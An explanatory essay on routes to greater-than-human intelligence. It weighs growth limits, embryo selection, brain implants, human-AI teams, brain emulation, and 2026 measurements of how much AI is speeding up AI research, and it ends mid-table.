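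Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis disagree only about when the S-curves will level off, but that disagreement is very large. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) gives Modis's maximum for computers as 10²⁵ and Kurzweil's as at least 10⁵⁰, a difference of about 83 doublings.

Something that grows along an S-curve can also rise enormously before it levels off. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room that remains, so at 1% of the ceiling, the rate is only 1% below its starting value. With 43 doublings available, that point comes after about 36. Until then, nobody could tell from the growth rate alone that a ceiling existed.

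Hawkins's "a bit sooner" could also mean much sooner. At 2% growth a year, 43 doublings take about 1,500 years, but at one doubling every two years they take 86. In Solomonoff's example, where each cycle is shorter than the last, they would take less than four years, although the 31st doubling would have to finish in less time than light needs to travel halfway round the Earth. A minimum cycle time would slow that growth long before energy ran out.

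The Earth's resources rule out growth that eventually passes every level. The Sun will last for about another five billion years, and all the sunlight reaching the Earth in that time could power roughly 10⁵⁵ bit erasures. Reversible computers could do more with the same energy, but a computer with finite memory has only finitely many states, so without new input it would eventually repeat itself. "Without limit" is defensible only if it means that the physical ceiling is very high, perhaps tens of thousands or trillions of times humanity's present total. Vinge's singularity needs no more than that, but any particular technology might still be unable to get near the ceiling.

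## Raising human intelligence by biology, interfaces and networks

Biology, interfaces and networks all build on the human brain, so people remain part of every cycle of improvement. People grow up, learn and talk at speeds that technology has hardly changed.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and chooses which embryo to transfer to the womb. Embryo selection for intelligence bases that choice on a genetic prediction called a polygenic score. Thousands of common genetic variants each have a tiny association with intelligence test scores. The polygenic score adds up the variants an embryo carries, weighting each by the strength of its association in large studies of other people. Selection does not alter the embryo's DNA, so the parents could have had the same child without it.

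The average gain depends on how well the score predicts intelligence and on how many embryos there are. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose that a score has a correlation of r with IQ. Siblings' scores have about half the variance of scores in the whole population, so the top-scoring embryo should exceed the family's average by about

15 × r × m ÷ √2 points,

where m is how far, in standard deviations, the highest of n random draws lies above the mean on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

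In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19. These figures correspond to a genetic score that explains half the variation in intelligence (r² = 0.5), and no such score existed. Even so, they expected the effects over the next 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

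Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score instead. It explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability (r² = 0.043) among 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired the men's genomes at random, simulated the embryos each pair might produce, and found an average gain of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. Almost all of the difference from Shulman and Bostrom's estimate comes from the quality of the score. With an r² of 0.043 instead of 0.5, their formula gives 3.4 points for ten embryos instead of 11.5.

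The gain grows much more slowly than the number of embryos. By Karavani and colleagues' approximation, 1,000 embryos give only 1.7 times the gain of ten. Using the exact values of m raises this to 2.1 times.

Better scores have since roughly doubled the estimates. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the companies that sell these tests, reports that Herasight expects about six points from five embryos. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics published a new model in September 2026 that explains about 19% of the variation. Nucleus reported a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, but this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out. The gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. A more sceptical simulation, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*,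 estimated a maximum gain of about six points from ten embryos.

| Estimate | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, with an ideal score | – | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, with a score from 2018 | 2.5 | 3 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | – | 6 at most |
| Herasight's estimate | 6 | – |
| Nucleus's estimate | 5.4 | 7.2 |

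Some of the remaining disagreement is about measurement. The UK Biobank, a health study that supplies much of the data, used a reasoning test that takes only a few minutes. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.45 shows up as about 0.35, so estimates that correct for this are higher. Part of the accuracy of polygenic scores also comes from differences between families, such as ancestry and upbringing, which do not help parents choose among their own embryos. According to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, such differences accounted for about half of the scores' predictive power. Nucleus tested its model on siblings, which avoids most of this problem.

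No study has yet followed children selected in this way into adulthood. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that screening embryos with polygenic scores was not ready for clinical use. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

The gain is also only an average. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average intelligence who choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in intelligence. Their child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below 100. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the same team, also describes a test on real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest genetic score for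 height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families, and height scores are much more accurate than intelligence scores.

A gain of seven points could still matter to research, because a small shift in an average has a large effect at the extremes. If every child gained seven points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. But only 2–3% of American babies come from IVF. If their parents all selected for intelligence and nobody else did, the number above 145 would rise by about 8%. In a survey reported in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026), 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits, so attitudes may be less of an obstacle than IVF. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts its cost in the United States at $15,000, and the woman needs weeks of hormones and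 minor surgery.

Embryo selection would do little to speed up its own improvement. The selected children need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. They might then improve the genetic scores used for selection, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that scores based on common variants can add at most about nine IQ points when parents choose the best of ten embryos. Two decades of brilliant work on those scores could therefore add only a couple of points to the gain Nucleus already claims.

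### Repeated selection and gene editing

*Iterated embryo selection* would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and grow those cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make new embryos and then select again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130.

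These numbers are far larger than anything else in human biology offers. *New Paper* (2013), a note from MIRI, the AI research institute where Shulman had worked, suggested that repeated selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, besides brain emulation, that is powerful enough to affect whether safe AI arrives before other kinds.

The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016 and produced healthy pups from them, but human cells have been harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by placing the nuclei of skin cells in donated eggs. Fewer than one in ten of the fertilised eggs grew for about six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. This method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it would not supply hundreds of embryos. SynBioBeta's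 *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* explains that companies are interested even without repeated selection, because laboratory-grown eggs would give parents more embryos to choose from.

It is also unclear what a gain of 130 points would mean. IQ ranks people against one another, and nobody has ever been at the level of 230, almost nine standard deviations above the mean. Researchers estimate the effects of variants from people within the ordinary range, and nobody knows whether those effects would keep adding up so far outside it. Side effects could add up too. Carmi Lab mentions that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. The added risk may be minor for a child who gains six points but serious after ten rounds of selection.

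Repeated selection speeds up breeding, but the children still have to grow up. Ten rounds would take about five years, and a full cycle, including childhood, would take about 30. If it produced a generation far more capable than any earlier humans, Vinge would probably have counted that as greater-than-human intelligence. Those people might then switch to a method with a shorter cycle.

Gene editing changes DNA instead of choosing among existing combinations, so it could give a child useful variants that neither parent has. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, after trying to disable a single gene to protect them from HIV. Raising intelligence would take many more changes. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives figures for height that show the scale of the problem. One variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre per copy,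 so making someone ten centimetres taller would require changing both copies of at least 50 variants, and perhaps as many as 500.

The editor would also have to know which variants to change. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in polygenic scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function. Many of them probably predict a trait only because they sit close to the variant that affects it, so changing them would not change the trait. Embryo selection avoids this problem because an embryo that inherits the predictive variant usually inherits the one that affects the trait as well.

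One proposal is to edit the stem cells that produce sperm and then help the edited cells multiply. A commenter on *Methods for strong human germline engineering* points out that the changes that make a cell outgrow its healthy neighbours are close to those that cause cancer. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, sees embryo editing as tightening the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution, but each cycle of that loop would still take a human generation.

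Treatments for adults could have much shorter cycles, since a drug works within hours, but the available drugs have not done much for healthy people. In an experiment published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers three common stimulants before a difficult packing puzzle. The volunteers tried harder, but the quality of their effort fell. A drug that made chemists much better at discovering such drugs could give biology a fast feedback loop. Nobody has found such a drug, and testing the safety of each new one would still take years.

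### How far a brain can be improved

The size of the head limits how large an improved brain can be. Caesarean sections have relaxed the limit set by the birth canal, and most of the brain's growth comes after birth. But a bigger brain may not bring much benefit. Brain-scan studies find a correlation of only about 0.25 between brain size and intelligence, so a brain 10% larger than average goes with about four extra IQ points. Larger brains also need proportionally more wiring. Across mammals, doubling the grey matter, which contains most of the nerve cells, goes with about 2.3 times as much white matter, which connects them.

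Energy is less of a problem than it was for our ancestors. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. Doubling that would take about 400 extra calories a day, which most people in rich countries could easily eat. Supplying the extra blood and carrying away the heat would be harder.

Nerve speed is the most rigid limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, more than two million times slower than light, and many of the thin fibres in the cortex carry them at only about one metre a second. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second. Every human brain has these limits, so embryo selection cannot remove them. Biology therefore cannot produce the simplest kind of superhuman mind Vinge described, a human-like mind running thousands of times faster.

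Biological enhancement could produce better minds without making nerves faster. John von Neumann's brain had about the same size, power supply and nerve speed as anyone else's. A population in which his ability was common is therefore physically possible, and it might do a century's research in a few decades.

### Connecting brains to computers

In 1993 Vinge thought that a neural link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit a second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought the problem would be vastly harder if the link had to add to the brain's existing pathways instead of taking one over.

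Implants have proved useful at much lower rates. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received the first human implant from the company Neuralink in January 2024. He moves a cursor by imagining the movement, and later that year he reached 8 bits a second in a test of selecting squares on a grid. On a grid of 1,024 squares, where each correct choice conveys 10 bits, that would mean a choice every 1.25 seconds. Most of the implant's threads had slipped out of place in the weeks after surgery, but after Neuralink changed the software that interprets the signals, his speed rose above its earlier level.

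Other implants decode speech from the brain activity of people who can no longer talk clearly. In 2023 two Californian teams reached 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024 another team got 97.5% of words right at about 32 words a minute. Ordinary English carries roughly five bits a word, so these rates are between 2.5 and 6.5 bits a second before allowing for mistakes.

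The electrodes can pick up more than this. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second in sheep. Its researchers played sounds to the animals and measured how much information the brain recordings contained about those sounds. But the sheep were not choosing to send messages, and the limit on how fast people can send them may lie in the person rather than the electrodes.

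### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, argued for such a limit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter of English adds about one bit, because readers can largely guess it from the preceding letters. One champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded memorised a scrambled cube in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so he absorbed nearly 12 bits a second. Memory contests and video games gave similar results.

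The eyes, by contrast, take in more than a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister inferred that a high-speed brain implant would run into the same limit as speech and typing, so a user might do just as well with a keyboard or telephone.

Other researchers count differently. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, a figure they reached by measuring how unpredictable syllables are rather than the meaning of longer passages. That is still less than half the rate Vinge hoped to offer stroke patients. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister leave out the constant unconscious adjustments that keep a person upright or guide a hand to a cup. Someone who types ten letters a second is also controlling dozens of muscles. An implant might use some of this capacity, as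 Arbaugh's does when it reads the signals for movement.

A person can think a great deal while producing little output. A chess player may think for half an hour and then announce a move that carries about five bits. This makes a faster connection less valuable, because it would save only the moment spent announcing the move. Similarly, a reader can see a page of a physics textbook at a glance and still need an hour to understand it. An implant that delivered the page faster would save almost none of that hour.

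A connection might help more if it reached deeper than the senses and muscles. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, which normally work as one mind. Vinge (2010) paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea that computers might become a "neo-neocortex", an extra layer of brain that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. This would change how people think, but nobody knows how to translate between a computer's data and the brain's way of representing an idea, which differs from person to person.

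Vinge had suggested in 1993 that the brain might do the translating itself if the connection were present while the brain was growing. He proposed experiments on animal embryos, which might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". The case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads, suggests that something similar may be possible in humans. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. If an implant has to be there from the start, however, progress would be limited to the pace of biological development, and users would be stuck with the model they grew up with.

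Adult implants have a shorter cycle, but each new design needs surgery and years of trials. The computer outside the skull improves much faster. A better program can help every user on the day it comes out, whether it reaches them through electrodes or a screen. Most of the growth on this route would therefore come from the computer, and an implant would be worth the surgery only if it let people use that computer much better than they can with their eyes and hands.

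### Teams of people and machines

In his 1993 essay, Vinge also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wondered how much better a person could do with a program's help. He hoped such teams would encourage research on intelligence amplification, as computer entrants had encouraged AI research. Years later, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence*, he repeated the proposal and noted that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, had made it too.

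Kasparov played the first such match in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each used a chess program, and they drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs cancelled out his advantage in calculation. *The Rise and Fall* describes a series of "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and machines, that began in 2005. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first one, ahead of grandmasters with powerful machines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov attributed their success to a better process for working with their programs.

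For a few years, chess teams of humans and computers, nicknamed centaurs, looked like a model for the future. *How To Become A Centaur* argued that humans would remain better than computers at some things, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. That is no longer true in chess, where programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Correspondence players are still allowed to use computers and take days over each move, and nearly all the games in their recent world championship finals have been draws.

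The reason applies well beyond chess. Suppose a program answers 90% of questions correctly and its user 70%. If the user overrules it on a random fifth of the questions, the team gets 86% right, which is better than the user alone but worse than the program. The team beats the program only if the user can recognise when the program is likely to be wrong.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The bird experts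 knew when to trust the AI. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions.

Those experiments used AI systems that are now very old, but some later results look similar. In a trial published in late 2024, doctors diagnosed difficult cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading AI model. Access to GPT-4 barely improved their scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals who used AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

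In early 2025 the evaluation group METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By METR's follow-up later that year, the tools had probably begun to save time, but it was hard to measure how much because many programmers did not want to do the tasks without AI.

A human-AI team improves whenever its AI does, so improvements can follow each other quickly. But the chess result suggests that the human share of the improvement shrinks as the AI gets better. People may remain useful for longer where there is no agreed way to score answers, as in deciding what a company should make or which question is worth studying. Once the person contributes nothing to the team's performance, any further growth comes from the AI alone.

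### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar tendency in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance in the first set of groups. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from faces and took turns speaking more equally.

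Other researchers doubted this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that the members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking did not help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data in the same year and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found the factor, and how a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' individual skill. The larger sample makes some general factor likely, but several of the original researchers worked on the 2021 study, and the role of individual ability is still in dispute.

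Even if the factor is real, it shows only that some groups are better than others at many things, not that a group is more intelligent than its best member. There is separate evidence that a well-organised network can do better than its members could alone. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on each move of a game against Kasparov. He won, but said he had never put so much effort into a game, and hardly any of the voters could have troubled him alone. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem. About 27 people contributed, and they had an answer in 37 days.

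In both cases much depended on how people combined their efforts. The voters against Kasparov relied heavily on a few strong players who analysed the position for everyone else. Vinge had suggested a kind of "Rules of Order" for human-computer groups, to keep attention on the problem and separate people's expertise from their egos. Such rules can spread as fast as software, without surgery or waiting for children to grow up, but they cannot make members think or talk faster. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a thousand people almost half a million, too many for everyone to work together directly, so large groups have to divide into smaller ones that know little about each other's work.

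### What would count as a network waking up

In 1993 Vinge thought the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing faster than the other projects he proposed and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He believed the "group mind" of Usenet, an early discussion network, was already keeping the world's computers from breaking down under their own complexity.

By a network "waking up", Vinge must have meant more than its being able to do what no individual can. Human networks met that standard long ago, so the singularity would have begun before he named it. No single person could design and make a modern computer chip, and no single scientist knows more than a small part of science.

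A stricter test is whether the network can direct itself as a whole. The global economy solves enormous supply problems, but nobody can ask it a question and get a considered answer, and it does not shift its effort from one problem to another as a person does. A network that could take on an unfamiliar problem in any field, assign the work, and regularly beat both its best members and its best programs would have a strong claim to superhuman performance. The 50,000 voters passed a small version of this test for one game, though chess programs soon passed it more convincingly.

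None of this would show that the network had experiences. Putnam's definition excluded any creature whose parts could feel pain on their own, which rules out a network of people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that a materialist has no good reason for this exclusion. He argued that the United States takes in information, represents itself, and reacts to threats in ways that would count as signs of consciousness in an animal, so on materialist principles it is probably conscious already. Many readers take this as a reason to doubt one of the premises. People inside such a network could hardly tell by observation whether it was conscious.

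Improving a network creates a feedback loop only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The internet has cut the time it takes to find a paper or reach a colleague from weeks to seconds. But reading the paper, persuading the colleague and training a new researcher take about as long as they did in 1993, and once communication is nearly instant, these steps take up almost all the time between improvements. A network can shorten them only if its machines do them instead of people.

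## Growth through AI and brain emulation

AI programs and emulated brains are both software, so neither needs 25 years to mature, and people do not have to carry out every step between one improvement and the next.

### What software minds can do

Copying a trained AI takes minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, fills about two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in under three minutes. Each copy needs chips to run on, but training takes so much computing that the same chips can afterwards run many copies. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, and two for each token it later reads or writes. If developers spend 90 days training a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens in the next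 90 days, enough for nearly 600,000 copies working at ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

Developers can also save a software mind, change it, and restore the saved version if the change does harm. They can test a thousand altered copies side by side, whereas a parent who selects an embryo waits decades to see one result. Copies of an AI can also share directly what they learn. During training, thousands of chips hold the same model and process different text, then average the changes each one computes, so every copy learns from text it never processed. A human teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the pupil has to work it out again. AI copies that have learned separately for a long time mostly lose this advantage, because their parameters no longer match.

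Copies also share the same faults. If one has a blind spot, the others will probably miss the same thing, so a thousand copies are less useful than a thousand different researchers of equal ability.

A digital mind can also run faster than a brain, but a human-like mind that was faster without being better in kind would be only what Vinge calls weakly superhuman. His example of a dog's mind run at high speed makes speed look less useful than it would be for a human mind, because dogs do not build on earlier dogs' discoveries. A thousand researchers who thought a thousand times faster would do a million researcher-years of thinking in a year, and could use some of it to design better minds. Weak superhumanity could therefore lead to the strong kind, though more slowly if the researchers had to wait for experiments that run at normal speed.

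### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce a particular person's mind without anyone having to understand how that mind works. Scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, image them, trace every nerve cell and connection, and run the result as a computer model. AI developers instead start with a network of random numbers and train it, so the finished system need not resemble a brain.

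Researchers have carried out parts of this plan on small brains. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million connections. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple working model that correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its feeding tube when it tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

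AI software did most of the tracing for the fly brain map, but people spent about 33 person-years correcting it. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a human brain map would take 20 million person-years, so emulation depends on much better AI.

Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not show how strongly each connection acts or how experience changes it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does. Nobody knows how much detail beyond the wiring an emulation would need. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a model of firing neurons were enough, and 10²⁵ if the model had to include the cells' metabolism. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so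 the first estimate corresponds to about a thousand H100s and the second to about ten billion.

If an emulation did work, its owners could copy it the same day, but improving it would be much harder. AI developers have the procedure that made their system, so they can change the data, the network or the training method and run the procedure again. A genome and a lifetime of experience made the brain, and the scan records neither. The owners would have a working mind with perhaps a hundred trillion connections and no instructions for modifying it. They could run it faster, or scan more talented people. They could also try random changes on copies and keep the ones that helped, but most changes would do harm, and each trial might hurt someone if emulations are conscious.

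Emulation would thus begin with weak superhumanity, and emulated researchers might then reach strong superhumanity by building an AI. By 2026, AI was far ahead, and it was the only one of these routes where anyone could measure the feedback loop.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

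The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

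Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The internal models rule that story out, in his view. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

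A faster pace is evidence for the feedback loop only if AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People devised that method, and any good human idea can raise the pace for a while. METR thought such causes probably mattered in late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

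Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the question. The benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, many of which the newest models have nearly mastered, so nobody knows how far the result extends to messier work.

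Anthropic's own account of its progress changed over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of less than two. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

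In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the amended version of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is a forecast by people with very good information, and investors should take it seriously, but it adds no evidence to METR's measurement of what had already happened.

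### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than progress has. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, whose growth did not quicken, so the part that comes from better methods must have grown two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, then

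research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments),

and labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

A second estimate is based on the amount of code written. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that this implies that researchers' output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, because AI systems can easily write longer code than a task needs, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

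Cotra presents the factor of ten as a sign of how powerful the tools have become, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it also means that a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace of progress. Whether the growth sustains itself depends on how soon the faster progress can produce the next tenfold increase.

### Choosing experiments

Experiments take scarce computing power, so an AI that chose them better could speed up research even without more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*. In each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, a "Researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. The Researcher could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The team also recruited 24 human experts,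 at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The main score compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

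The recent models had become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the best scores, regardless of how much computing a model used, kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. In Vinge's terms, this looks more like progress towards weak superhumanity than towards strong superhumanity.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas, and it judged that none contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature. The best submissions mostly combined or adapted known methods. However, the human experts didn't invent anything either, so short tasks on a single chip may give little reason to. The models also had weaknesses that the strongest human runs did not. The experts in those runs measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment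 to check whether a gain was due to chance.

The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When the team withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer by testing whether a model can identify which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Those preferences are partly a matter of opinion, since other human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only about 77% of the time.

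### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

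In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most other methods draw on the intelligence that pretraining creates (Pachocki, 2026). He also released the company's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

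The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and used computing power that had been available for some time. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the timing well. Unlike the feedback loop, it also predicts that the fall should slow down once the backlog runs out.

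Raschka wishes the record included how much computing went into each model. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the gains came from better methods or larger training runs. The test text was also all code, so training on more code could lower the loss without making a model much better at anything else.

Loss does not measure what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in reply, but stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models that anyone can download and that have equal loss, benchmark scores still rose about half as fast as at the overall frontier.

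### Does the speed-up compound?

The measurements cover roughly the same period but give very different answers about how much the pace changed:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | – | – | 1.9 |
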